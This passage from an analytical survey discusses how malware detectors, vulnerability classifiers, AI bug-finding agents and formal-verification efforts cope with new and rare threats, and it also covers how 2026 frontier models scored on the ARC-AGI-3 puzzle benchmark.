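p = (1 + number of calibration files that fit no better) / (1 + number of calibration files).

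Suppose there are 19 malicious and 19 harmless calibration files. Only one malicious file fits the malicious class as poorly as the new file does, so the p-value for "malicious" is (1 + 1)/(1 + 19) = 0.10. No harmless file fits the harmless class as poorly as the new file does, so the p-value for "harmless" is 1/20 = 0.05. An ordinary classifier might call the new file malicious because that is the better match. A system that rejects files with no p-value above 0.10 would send it to an analyst.

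If the new file is malicious and comes from the same distribution as the 19 malicious calibration files, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20, from worst fit to best. It therefore has at most a 10% chance of being among the two worst fits, and so of getting a p-value for "malicious" of 0.10 or less. This guarantee holds for any scoring method, as long as the calibration files were not used in training.

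Distribution shift breaks this argument, because the 20 files are no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. Nearly all newer versions of a known family may fit worse than the calibration files, so the system may reject most of them. Even without shift, the guarantee limits how often the system rejects familiar files, but it doesn't cover how often the system rejects unfamiliar ones, which matters most for new threats. A new threat that closely imitates harmless software gets a high p-value for "harmless", so the system accepts it.

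Like conformal p-values, FARM's boundaries come from older files, and FARM's results show how rejection behaves under shift. Guldemir and colleagues tested the system on 4,000 newer files from the eight families in its training set. It rejected 32% of them overall, with rates ranging from 0% in one family to 72% in another.

Rejection lowered the share of files assigned to the wrong family from 18.6% of all files to 5.8% of those the system accepted. It also left 1,277 files for analysts, 54% of which the system would have classified correctly.

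A language model can review the rejected cases instead of a person. *Trident* treats a file as uncertain if it matches between one and six groups of behavior rules, and a language model then reads the record of what the program did. This review reduced the average false positive rate from 1.6% to 0.24%, while the share of malware detected fell only from 94.2% to 93.6%. On its own, the language model had flagged 8.8% of harmless programs in a separate sample, so it worked much better as a second check than as the main detector. Files that matched no rule counted as harmless without this review, so the system could still miss a threat whose behavior was entirely new.

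### Choosing which cases to label

Analysts who examine a rejected file also produce a label that developers can train on. In active learning, the system selects a limited number of recent cases for labeling, usually every month, and developers retrain the model with them. Most methods choose the cases about which the model is least certain. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) applied active learning to Android malware. Guldemir and colleagues describe its contribution as a training objective that separates stable files from drifting ones. They also cite it as the source for a detector's performance falling from 99% to 76% within six months of deployment.

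*DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares rejection and retraining directly. Its detector learns by reinforcement learning, gaining points for correct verdicts and losing points for wrong ones. Verdicts on malware count about ten times as much because only a tenth of the apps are malicious. The researchers trained the detector on the first year of each of two Android app collections and tested it on the following years.

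In one set of tests, the detector only classified apps. Each month the team set aside the apps about which it was least certain, had some labeled for retraining, or did both. These are the scores for area under time, on a scale of 0 to 100, using DREBIN features:

| Apps per month | Tested on 2015–2018 | Tested on 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| No rejection or retraining | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 400 rejected | 62.7 | 74.9 |
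| 50 labeled for retraining | 71.4 | 72.0 |
| 400 labeled for retraining | 73.4 | 77.4 |
| 400 rejected and 400 labeled | 77.5 | 86.0 |

On the older collection, labeling 50 apps a month helped far more than setting aside 400. On the newer one, it helped almost as much as setting aside 400. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of setting apps aside, because the score presumably covers only the apps that the detector still classified. Retraining improves the verdicts on later apps, including those that no analyst sees. The first 50 labels helped much more than the next 350.

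The 2026 conference paper, *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), reports average gains over ordinary classifiers of 8.66 points for a detector that only classifies and 10.90 points for one that can also reject. The new detector did worse than ordinary classifiers in some settings. With 400 labels a month and no rejection, the best ordinary classifier scored 81.6 on the older collection, 8.2 points more than the new detector. The best ordinary classifier scored 69.5 with 50 labels and 52.7 with none. In this case, the supply of recent labels made more difference than the choice of learning method.

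McFadden and colleagues cite estimates that an average company can review 80 samples a day and that Google's app store receives up to 10,000 apps a day. Their collections contain about 4,400 apps a month, so 50 labels cover roughly 1% of the apps and 400 cover 9%. At 10,000 apps a day, 1% is 100 apps, close to what one company's analysts could handle, while 9% is 900 apps, more than eleven times their capacity. The settings with the highest scores in the table are therefore unrealistic at that scale unless several companies share the work.

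Active learning also depends on the model being uncertain about the cases it gets wrong, because confident mistakes are rarely selected for labeling. In a second version of DRMD, the detector could learn to reject apps, and the team retrained it only on the apps it rejected. Under the highest rejection cost, it rejected fewer than three apps a month from the older collection and scored 53.7, which was worse than the version that never retrained. When the team added uncertain apps to bring the labels up to 50 a month, the score rose to 68.2.

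Random selection avoids this dependence. In one test in *Trident*, researchers retrained an ordinary malware detector every month after labeling a random 1% of the previous month's files, about 66 on average. The detector then missed 4.2% of malware instead of 6.4%. The paper also cites earlier work on the same collection in which random selection did about as well as more complex methods.

Labeling a random 1% of incoming files will probably miss a rare threat. If ten files of a new family arrive in a month, the chance of selecting at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With a hundred files, it is 63%. Random labeling therefore keeps a detector up to date mainly on threats that are already spreading.

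### Adapting from a handful of cases

Retraining needs enough new examples to change the model. It is faster to leave the model unchanged and add a reference point for the new threat. FARM stores the files it has flagged as unfamiliar and groups them by similarity. When at least ten form a dense cluster, it records their average position as a prototype, which an analyst can name. It assigns later files to the new family if they lie closest to that prototype. Guldemir and colleagues report an average F1 score of 0.85 on the families missing from training when FARM had a few labeled examples of each, compared with 0.94 after full retraining.

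The minimum of ten files protects against accidental clusters but excludes many rare threats. Nearly half of the families in EMBER2024 had five files or fewer. FARM also takes longer to collect ten files from a new family that resembles older ones. It flagged only 20% of Vobfus files, so about 50 would have to arrive before it had stored ten. That may be soon enough for malware that spreads widely, but an attacker who targets one company might use only a few files.

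FARM automatically collects examples for retraining from the files it has assigned to the new prototype. This saves labor but can reinforce early mistakes. Chen and colleagues' Android detector, for example, did much worse when trained on its own predictions than on correct labels.

In *Concept Drifts, Detector Evolves*, Ma, Shen and colleagues also avoid retraining. Using more than 130,000 Android apps from 2020 to 2025, they found that three detectors trained on the 2020 apps lost about 0.1 in F1 by late in the first year and an average of 0.3 after the second. Their system, LLMalware, combines features from several detectors with a language model's summary of how an app behaves when it runs. It then finds the most similar apps in a labeled collection by three measures of similarity and takes a vote. Its average F1 was about 10% higher than that of existing methods.

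As with the reference lists in DNA screening, one new entry is enough for the system to recognize similar apps. Like active learning, this method still needs a label from an expert or antivirus software. Both methods help with rare threats and with threats missing from the original data, once examples turn up. If the threat is entirely new, they can protect only later victims, because someone must first notice and label the early cases.

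Better features can reduce the need for new labels. *Trident* takes a majority vote among a language model, behavior rules and a detector that uses static features. Without any retraining, it caught 96.4% of malware with a false positive rate of 0.03%, slightly better on both counts than the detector with monthly retraining. The language model was newer than the 2019–2020 test files, so its training data may have included information about them. The team therefore also tested behavior rules on malware from 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff, and the rules caught 93.9% of it. But the team wrote those rules from other files in the same 2026 collection, so this test provides little evidence about families that appear after the rules are written.

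### Manufacturing examples

If real examples are scarce, developers can create artificial ones. A simple method, SMOTE, takes two examples of a rare class, x₁ and x₂, and creates a new one between them:

x = x₁ + u · (x₂ − x₁),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose one sample of a rare family contacts two servers and sends 10 messages an hour, and another contacts four servers and sends 30. With u = 0.5, the artificial sample contacts three servers and sends 20. This can prevent a detector from fixating on the exact values of two files. But if neither sample encrypts any files, none of the artificial ones will either, because 0 + u · (0 − 0) = 0.

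Modern generators are far more flexible but have a related limit. If developers fit a generator only to their training data, its output depends only on those data and on random numbers, which carry no information about future attacks. The same is true of any detector they train on that output. If the original data fit two possible new threats equally well, developers cannot use the artificial examples to tell which one will appear. The examples may still help a model make better use of the existing data, for instance by giving rare threats more weight in training.

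A generator can also combine known parts in new ways. In the earlier example of entry methods, targets and payloads, developers who know all 60 parts could generate every combination, including many that no one has recorded. This would improve coverage of existing threats that are missing from the data and of new threats that reuse old parts. The developers would still have to check which combinations work. Udandarao and colleagues found that image generators drew rare concepts wrongly, so a generator may represent other rare material badly too.

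Examples can add information that the training data lack only if they draw on another source. For instance, a packing program transforms malware in the same way whether a researcher or a criminal runs it, so packed copies of known malware are realistic examples of packing. However, Vieira and colleagues found that adding obfuscated files can make a detector worse on other collections.

Shykula and colleagues ran a controlled test of manufactured examples, making the training fakes themselves and keeping the deepfake detector's design the same. Training on fakes from one open-source generator greatly improved detection of Grok Imagine's clips, while training on fakes from another made the detector worse on average. Manufactured examples can therefore prepare a detector for a threat it has never trained on, but developers may not know which ones will help until they have real examples to test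 on.

Simulation can also make the resulting detectors look better than they are. Axelsson discusses a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which researchers inserted attacks into a simulated network. Detection rates fell sharply on attacks that the detectors' developers had not seen before, but the false positive rate did not rise. Harmless traffic changes on a real network, but Axelsson suspected that the researchers had left it much the same between training and testing while changing the attacks, and that this kept the false positive rate from rising.

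## Finding unknown software vulnerabilities

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit, for example to read private data. Widely used programs contain many vulnerabilities that nobody has reported. Most of these are rare threats rather than new ones, because the mistake was already in the code when model developers collected their training data, although nobody had labeled it as a mistake.

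Some developers look for unknown vulnerabilities with a classifier they have trained on functions (the short named pieces of a program) that experts labeled vulnerable or safe. Others give a general-purpose language model the source code and a way to run it.

### Classifiers trained on flaws and their fixes

If the vulnerable examples come from some projects and the safe ones from others, a classifier can score well by recognizing a project's naming habits, much as Arp and colleagues' classifier recognized an app store. Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) removed this shortcut in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* by pairing every vulnerable function with its fixed version. The two versions are almost identical and often differ only in a small edit, such as an added length check. The classifier therefore can't use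 coding style or project to tell them apart and has to judge the edit itself.

The team drew on three existing collections, including PrimeVul, which dates from 2024, and kept 8,065 pairs of C and C++ functions with mistakes in handling memory and other resources. They trained CodeBERT, a small language model for code, and tested it on 845 pairs that they had held back:

| Test pairs | Number | Both versions judged correctly |
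|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 398 | 39.5% |
| Known type of flaw, new pattern of fix | 178 | 22.5% |
| Flaws disclosed later | 121 | 19.8% |
| Projects absent from training | 148 | 18.9% |

Guessing at random on each member of a pair would get 25% of pairs right. The differences among the three lower scores could be due to chance, since each group is small, but the drop from 39.5% is too large to be explained that way.

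Ievtushenko and colleagues interpret scores below 25% as systematic misjudgment of the fixes. Their accuracy figures suggest a simpler explanation. Write a for the share of pairs with both verdicts right and s for the share in which both versions get the same verdict, so that exactly one verdict is right. Then

accuracy = a + s/2.

On unfamiliar projects, accuracy was 51.7%, so s = 2 × (51.7% − 18.9%), meaning the edit made no difference to the verdict in about 66% of pairs. In the other 51 pairs, the classifier got 28 right and 23 backwards, which is close to guessing. On later flaws, accuracy was 57.4%. The verdict stayed the same in more pairs, 75%, but the classifier got 24 of the other 30 right.

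The kind of shift also affected which errors the classifier made. On unfamiliar projects, it flagged 50.7% of the fixed functions, the highest false-alarm rate in any group. On later flaws, it missed 45.5% of the vulnerable functions, and misses were more common than false alarms. To explain the difference, Ievtushenko and colleagues examined the model's internal features, which place similar code close together. Later code lay further from all the training examples, both vulnerable and safe. Fixed functions from unfamiliar projects, which have their own conventions and library calls, lay closer to the average vulnerable training example than to the average safe one, so the classifier tended to flag them.

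The classifier missed about 46% of the flaws both in unfamiliar projects and in the later group, so the contrast between the two shifts is smaller than it first appears. It raised more false alarms in unfamiliar projects than in the later group, where it flagged about 40% of the fixed functions. The miss rate for unfamiliar projects and the false alarm rate for the later group are calculated from the overall error rates. Half the test functions are vulnerable, so the miss rate and the false alarm rate add up to twice the overall error rate.

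Some failures have causes other than missing examples. The classifier was right only 54.2% of the time on "use after free" flaws, in which a program uses memory it has already released, although the training data had 1,636 examples. It was right 72.2% of the time on writes beyond the end of a memory area. Ievtushenko and colleagues suggest that short excerpts seldom show when a program releases memory and which other parts of the program still refer to it. If so, adding more excerpts of the same kind would not help much.

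Qwen2.5-Coder, a much larger model with seven billion parameters, was 62.7% accurate over all test functions, hardly better than CodeBERT at 61.4%. Its confidence was also a poor guide to errors. Its accuracy fell from 68.0% on the most familiar tenth of the test functions to 53.9% on the least familiar tenth, while its average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%. Distance from the training examples was a better guide. CodeBERT's accuracy was 83.4% on the tenth closest to its training data and 47.9% on the tenth furthest away, so a team could send the most distant functions to an analyst.

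Base rates make these results worse in practice. Across all groups, CodeBERT missed 35% of vulnerable functions and flagged 42% of fixed ones. If one function in 1,000 were vulnerable and the classifier flagged safe functions at the same 42% rate, precision would be

0.001 × 0.65 / (0.001 × 0.65 + 0.999 × 0.42) ≈ 0.15%,

or about 650 false alarms for each real flaw. Ordinary functions may be easier to clear than recently fixed ones, which would improve this figure. On the other hand, the team cut long functions down to the lines around the edit, so the test partly told the classifier where to look.

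Classifiers of web attacks also do worse on threats newer than their training data. Huang, Valentim and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization on Cybersecurity Tasks with Multi-Modal Contrastive Learning*, sorted malicious web traffic into 15 attack types. With a random split, every method they tried was more than 84% accurate. When they trained on threats published before 2023 and tested on later ones, accuracy fell by almost 30%. Their method also learned from written descriptions of vulnerabilities, which change less over time than the traffic does. It reached 68.1% accuracy, 2.4 points more than a simple method based on word counts. Its average F1 across attack types was 30.1%, because every method failed on the types with few examples.

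### Models that read code and run it

A general-purpose model can search a program for vulnerabilities as an agent, meaning that it works in several steps and uses the results of each to choose the next. It reads the code and forms a hypothesis, for instance that a function uses a length supplied by the sender without checking it. It then writes an input that should cause a failure if the hypothesis is right, runs the program on it, and uses the result to revise the hypothesis or move on.

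Google introduced such an agent, Big Sleep, in 2024, and now also uses a system called CodeMender to repair flaws. Microsoft announced in April 2025 that its Security Copilot had helped find 20 flaws in open-source bootloaders, the programs that start a computer, according to SC Media.

The number of unknown vulnerabilities found by AI models grew quickly in 2026. In February, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. According to VentureBeat, these flaws had gone undetected through decades of expert review and millions of hours of fuzzing. Reviewers inside and outside Anthropic vetted each one before disclosure.

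Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives more detailed results for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the company used to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22, 2026, the results were:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by reviewers | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
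| Confirmed as real and high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |

Six independent security firms did most of the checking. They and Anthropic rejected 165 of the reports (9.4%) and found another 493 to be real but less serious than the model had estimated. The model's precision was therefore 90.6%, measured on ordinary code, where most functions are safe, rather than on a test set where half are flawed. A classifier like CodeBERT could not come close to that precision at a realistic base rate.

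Precision on the remaining reports will be lower than this figure if the reviewers started with the most convincing ones. The figure also excludes the 16,817 flaws that the model rated medium or low. On its public dashboard, Anthropic counts a flaw as confirmed even if it is a duplicate or the maintainers decline to fix it, so a confirmed flaw is not always previously unknown.

Companies that scanned their own code reported similar success. About 50 partners, together with Anthropic, found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. It considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers.

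None of these numbers measures how many flaws the models missed, because nobody has a complete list. Comparing models gives some indication. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Two updates are unlikely to have introduced most of the 271, so Opus 4.6 had probably missed many flaws that were already there, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. A clean result from one model is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe.

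Confirming and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. By May 22, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Many reports were still recent, but several maintainers said they were badly short of time, and some asked the company to slow down. Maintainers were also receiving many low-quality AI-generated reports from other people.

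### Why running the program helps

A model that only reads code relies on what it learned in training, so it can misjudge an unfamiliar program as easily as a classifier can. When the model runs the program, the outcome depends on the program itself. An input that makes the program write outside its memory will do so regardless of what was in the model's training data.

A model can be useful even if most of the vulnerabilities it proposes are not real. If only 5% were real and it reported all of them, 95 of every 100 reports would be false. If it runs the program to test each one and reports only those that produce a memory error, nearly all the reports will describe real errors, though attackers can't exploit every error.

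The model can also try again. If each attempt at a particular flaw has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. Wrong guesses use computing time but raise no false alarms. But attempts are not fully independent, and more of them will not help if the model never generates the right explanation. Running the program therefore removes false alarms more reliably than it prevents misses.

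Fuzzers have the same outside check but choose inputs differently. If a flaw occurs only when four particular bytes of the input have specific values, a random input will trigger it about once in 4.3 billion (2³²) tries. At 10,000 inputs a second, that takes five days on average. With eight bytes, it takes about 58 million years. Modern fuzzers have ways around simple conditions like this, but a model can read the required values in the code and supply them at once. This may be one reason why so much fuzzing had missed the flaws that Opus 4.6 found.

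Some flaws cause no visible failure. For example, a banking website that lets one customer open another's statements still runs normally and returns a well-formed page. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such mistakes logic bugs, meaning that the software breaks implicit rules for how it should work. They rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic compared four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best.

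A model can still run a test for a logic bug, but first it has to work out what the program is supposed to do. For a banking program, it may infer that customers should see only their own statements, because that is true of most banks. For an unusual program, the rule may be in the documentation or known only to the developers. The model's background knowledge then matters again, because running the program shows what it does but not whether the developers intended it.

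### New flaws of known types

A previously unknown flaw can belong to a familiar type. For example, a write beyond the end of a memory area may be new in a particular library, but researchers have known about this kind of mistake for decades. Public catalogs group flaws into such types, and the collection that Ievtushenko and colleagues used covers seven of them.

Anthropic's description of how Opus 4.6 works suggests that many of the vulnerabilities it found were new instances of known types. According to eSecurity Planet's *Claude Opus 4.6 Exposes Hundreds of Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, the model uses past fixes to find similar bugs that nobody has addressed, and looks for patterns that tend to cause problems. Both approaches depend on known types of bugs. The model can also work through a piece of logic to find which input would break it, which depends less on earlier examples.

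Logic bugs are further from familiar patterns because the rule they break is often specific to one program. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* describes a logic bug that criminals used language models to find in a popular open-source administration tool. The bug came from an assumption about trust that the developers had written into the code. Traditional automated tools might miss such a mistake because it causes no crash. But the bug was a new case of an old type of error, misplaced trust.

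Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the types of vulnerabilities that people discover, though this could mean a different mix of known types. The counts above are strong evidence that models can find unrecorded flaws, but much weaker evidence that they can find unknown kinds of flaw, because none of the counts identifies a type that security researchers had not already described.

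The models also did not need a labeled collection of vulnerable code for this task. Anthropic states that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security skills, which came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) of Google Cloud likewise writes that general-purpose models can excel at finding flaws without being designed for it. Their training text probably includes many vulnerability reports and fixes, though, so it covered the types of flaw well even if it did not include these instances. General-purpose models have also improved on puzzles designed to be new, which test more directly how far they can go beyond familiar types.

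### Proofs that cover every input

Fuzzers and agents run a program on only some inputs, so their tests cannot show for certain how it behaves on the rest. Statistical bounds such as the rule of three do not apply to inputs that an attacker chooses. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a property holds for every possible input.

A short example shows how a proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. Suppose a program copies its input into a memory area with 100 slots, numbered 0 to 99. The variable i is the number of the next slot, and the program writes only while i is below 100. The claim to prove is that 0 ≤ i ≤ 100 at every step:

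- At the start, i = 0, so the claim holds.
- If i is below 100, the program writes to slot i, which exists, and adds 1. The new value is at most 100, so the claim still holds.
- If i is 100, the program stops writing.

The program therefore never writes outside the area, however long the input is. Proofs about real software use the same kind of reasoning, but a single proof can need thousands of such claims. Specialists used to spend years writing them, so few projects could afford a proof.

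Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem had Claude write the proofs. They started from fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Each test passes generated inputs to a library through an entry point. The team turned the test's expected outcome into a property to prove, namely that for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check.

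EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude took a few weeks to prove that 239 entry points in 123 libraries would not crash. There are more than 10^150,000,000 different inputs under 64 MB, so testing could never cover a meaningful share of them. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. During this work, Claude also found and patched bugs that had gone undetected for years.

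A small program at the core of the proof checker Rocq verified every step, so nobody has to read 180 million lines to trust the result. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this kind of checking makes proofs one of the best uses of language models. If a model produces a false step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. The model's training affects whether it finds a proof, but hardly affects whether an accepted proof is valid. This is a stronger outside check than running the program, which confirms only what happens on one input.

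### What the proofs leave out

A proof applies to a mathematical model of the computer, so its guarantee does not hold where a real machine differs from that model. Anthropic's proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of the Linux operating system. They cover code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design much less common than the x86 design in most PCs and servers. A library compiled for x86 has different machine instructions, so the proof does not carry over automatically.

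*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof for a complete 64-bit x86 program running under Linux. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 believe it is the first published proof of its kind. They aim to develop a reusable method that combines AI models with expert guidance. x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V. Both projects verify compiled programs rather than the source code they are translated from, so a compiler mistake cannot invalidate the proofs.

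The guarantee also covers only the chosen entry points, and a library may have other functions that no fuzz test calls. Anthropic is publishing some specifications that Claude could not prove. The programs they describe may still be safe, since a failed proof attempt does not show that there is a flaw. Where Claude patched a library before proving the property, the guarantee applies only to the patched version, and anyone running the old version still has the bug.

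The largest omission is any behavior the property does not cover. A library that checks digital certificates could satisfy the no-crash property and still accept every forged certificate. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a widely used cryptography library, that would have let attackers forge certificates. To rule out such a flaw, someone would have to state precisely which certificates the library should accept and prove that it accepts no others.

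In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that a checked AI-written proof shows only that its model meets its specification, and that choosing the right model and specification becomes the main difficulty as proofs become easier to produce. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but notes that verified systems can still have bugs.

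A specification can therefore have coverage gaps too. Its writers list the properties they know are important, but a new type of attack may break one they didn't list, or exploit a hardware feature that the mathematical model omits. Within the stated property and model, though, the proof holds even for inputs that no one has recorded or thought of yet.

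## General-purpose models on problems designed to be new

Most of the software flaws that language models found were of familiar types, so they are weak evidence of how models handle unfamiliar kinds of problems. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks that the researcher François Chollet started in 2019, tests this more directly. It is meant to measure how efficiently a system learns something new rather than how much it already knows.

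### Keeping the puzzles out of the training data

In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The organizers kept the test puzzles private, but the public puzzles resembled them closely. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that developers could exploit this resemblance by having a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then training it on the reasoning that worked.

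The foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. It cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 in which the prompt gave the colors only as numbers and never mentioned ARC-AGI. In its reasoning, the model still matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as the benchmark does.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. Of these, 25 are public and 110 are private. The foundation uses half of the private games to test commercial models and accepts a small risk of leaks because these models run on their developers' servers. It uses the other half for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and share few of their mechanics. None of the games use letters, numbers or recognizable pictures, and the designers avoided similarities to existing video games.

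The designers checked that two games differed by comparing the lengths of programs that solve them. For example, if each game takes a 200-line program but a single program of 200 lines or fewer solves both, that program is at most half as long as the other two combined, and the games are probably too similar.

All the games nevertheless draw on the same basic ideas, such as objects that persist, symmetry, gravity, and characters that pursue goals. These ideas appear many times in any large model's training data. The games are therefore out-of-distribution in their rules but not in the ideas behind them.

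### Playing a game without instructions

One of the public games is ls20. At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 possible colors and chooses an action. Four keys move a small block around a maze. The block must reach an exit, which opens only if a symbol in the corner of the screen matches the one at the exit. Moving the block over a certain tile changes the symbol in the corner. Every move uses energy, and the player has three lives.

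Nobody tells the player any of this. A sensible player tries each key, sees which cells change and works out which object the keys control. If the exit stays shut, the player might remember that the corner symbol changed when the block crossed a tile, and cross the tile again to see whether the symbol changes again. Later levels add new mechanics, so the player has to keep revising the rules. Random moves win the first level about once in 355 attempts, which the designers allow because first levels serve as tutorials.

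Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²,

with a cap slightly above the human level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes only a fifteenth of the score. A model that finished every first level in 3.7 times the human number of actions, and nothing else, would score about 0.5%.

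### The rise in scores

That was roughly the best result at launch. These are official scores on private games, where the adapted setup preserves more of the model's reasoning from one move to the next:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

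*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November scores from ARC Prize. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did better on the standard setup, scoring 79% according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 81.2%, from the results the foundation released in December.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, rose almost as far. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 (Chollet et al., 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*), and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026.

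These gains may have come from the models becoming better at combining learned ideas, from developers training them on similar puzzles, or from help provided by the test setup.

### How much the setup contributed

On the standard setup, a model can carry written notes from one move to the next but loses the rest of its reasoning. The adapted setup keeps the reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, lowering the amount of reasoning from the maximum to medium cut GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 38.6% on the standard setup, but the score hardly changed on the adapted setup (98.6% and 98.4%). On the standard setup, the model may therefore have used much of the extra reasoning to work out the same things again.

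OpenAI had seen a similar effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when its reasoning was retained and long histories were condensed.

Better memory doesn't give a model any information about a game's rules, but some setups include advice from people who know the games. The foundation hired researchers to build general software around a model using three public games, then tested it on others. The software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another game. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had unchanged models write each game's rules as a program and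 test it against what had happened so far. But their 99% is for the easier public games, and they reran games with low scores using a second model and kept the better score.

The model was the same in the runs that scored 62.7% and 99.9%, so the setup explains most of that gap. It cannot explain the rise from 0.5% to 70.3%, because the standard setup changed little. At launch, the standard setup already passed the model's whole reply to the next turn, which allowed the model to keep notes. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs, a successful competition team, also credited better base models and the ability to process images, and found that its hand-designed tools made results worse.

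### Practice and reasoning

Training on similar puzzles clearly helped models on ARC-AGI-2. The winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, later scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A model that small has little general knowledge, so it probably learned most of what it needed from such puzzles.

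The evidence for ARC-AGI-3 is less direct. Developers had seen the format since a preview in July 2025 and could have generated thousands of similar games. The foundation tries to exclude models prepared specially for the benchmark, but it cannot inspect the training data of commercial models. Outsiders also cannot count the relevant training examples the way researchers did for image concepts. Either targeted practice or a large general improvement could explain the jump from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September.

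Memorized solutions are unlikely to explain GPT-6 Astra's results, because the private games have different mechanics from the public ones. Practice on a limited range of similar games should produce uneven results, like the 97.1% and 0% that the foundation's researchers got with Opus 4.6. But GPT-6 Astra finished nearly everything on the adapted setup, which practice could explain only if it covered the possible mechanics very densely.

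The model's notes suggest that it worked out rules during play. In the game s5i5, it used its own shorthand to record the current level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms. ARC Prize describes this as a compact symbolic model of the game. It also found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of this kind, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but thought it was unknown how robust the ability was.

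*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that agents using an open model offline scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The agents tried a few actions at a time and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so whatever it learned about them went into those files and its working context. But one chosen submission used weights trained by reinforcement learning on earlier runs, and that training may have improved how the agent explored.

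The effects of practice and reasoning are therefore hard to separate. A model could learn how to explore from similar games, then use that skill to discover rules it has never seen. Retraining a frontier model without puzzle games could measure how much practice contributes, but only the model's developer could do this.

The games also give the player advantages that a security detector usually lacks when it judges a new file or message. The player can experiment, the rules stay fixed while it does so, and the game indicates when a level is complete.

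### Small models on unfamiliar combinations

Researchers can fully control the training data in experiments with small models. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on artificial tasks with strings of letters. The models used chain-of-thought reasoning, which means they wrote out intermediate steps before the answer.

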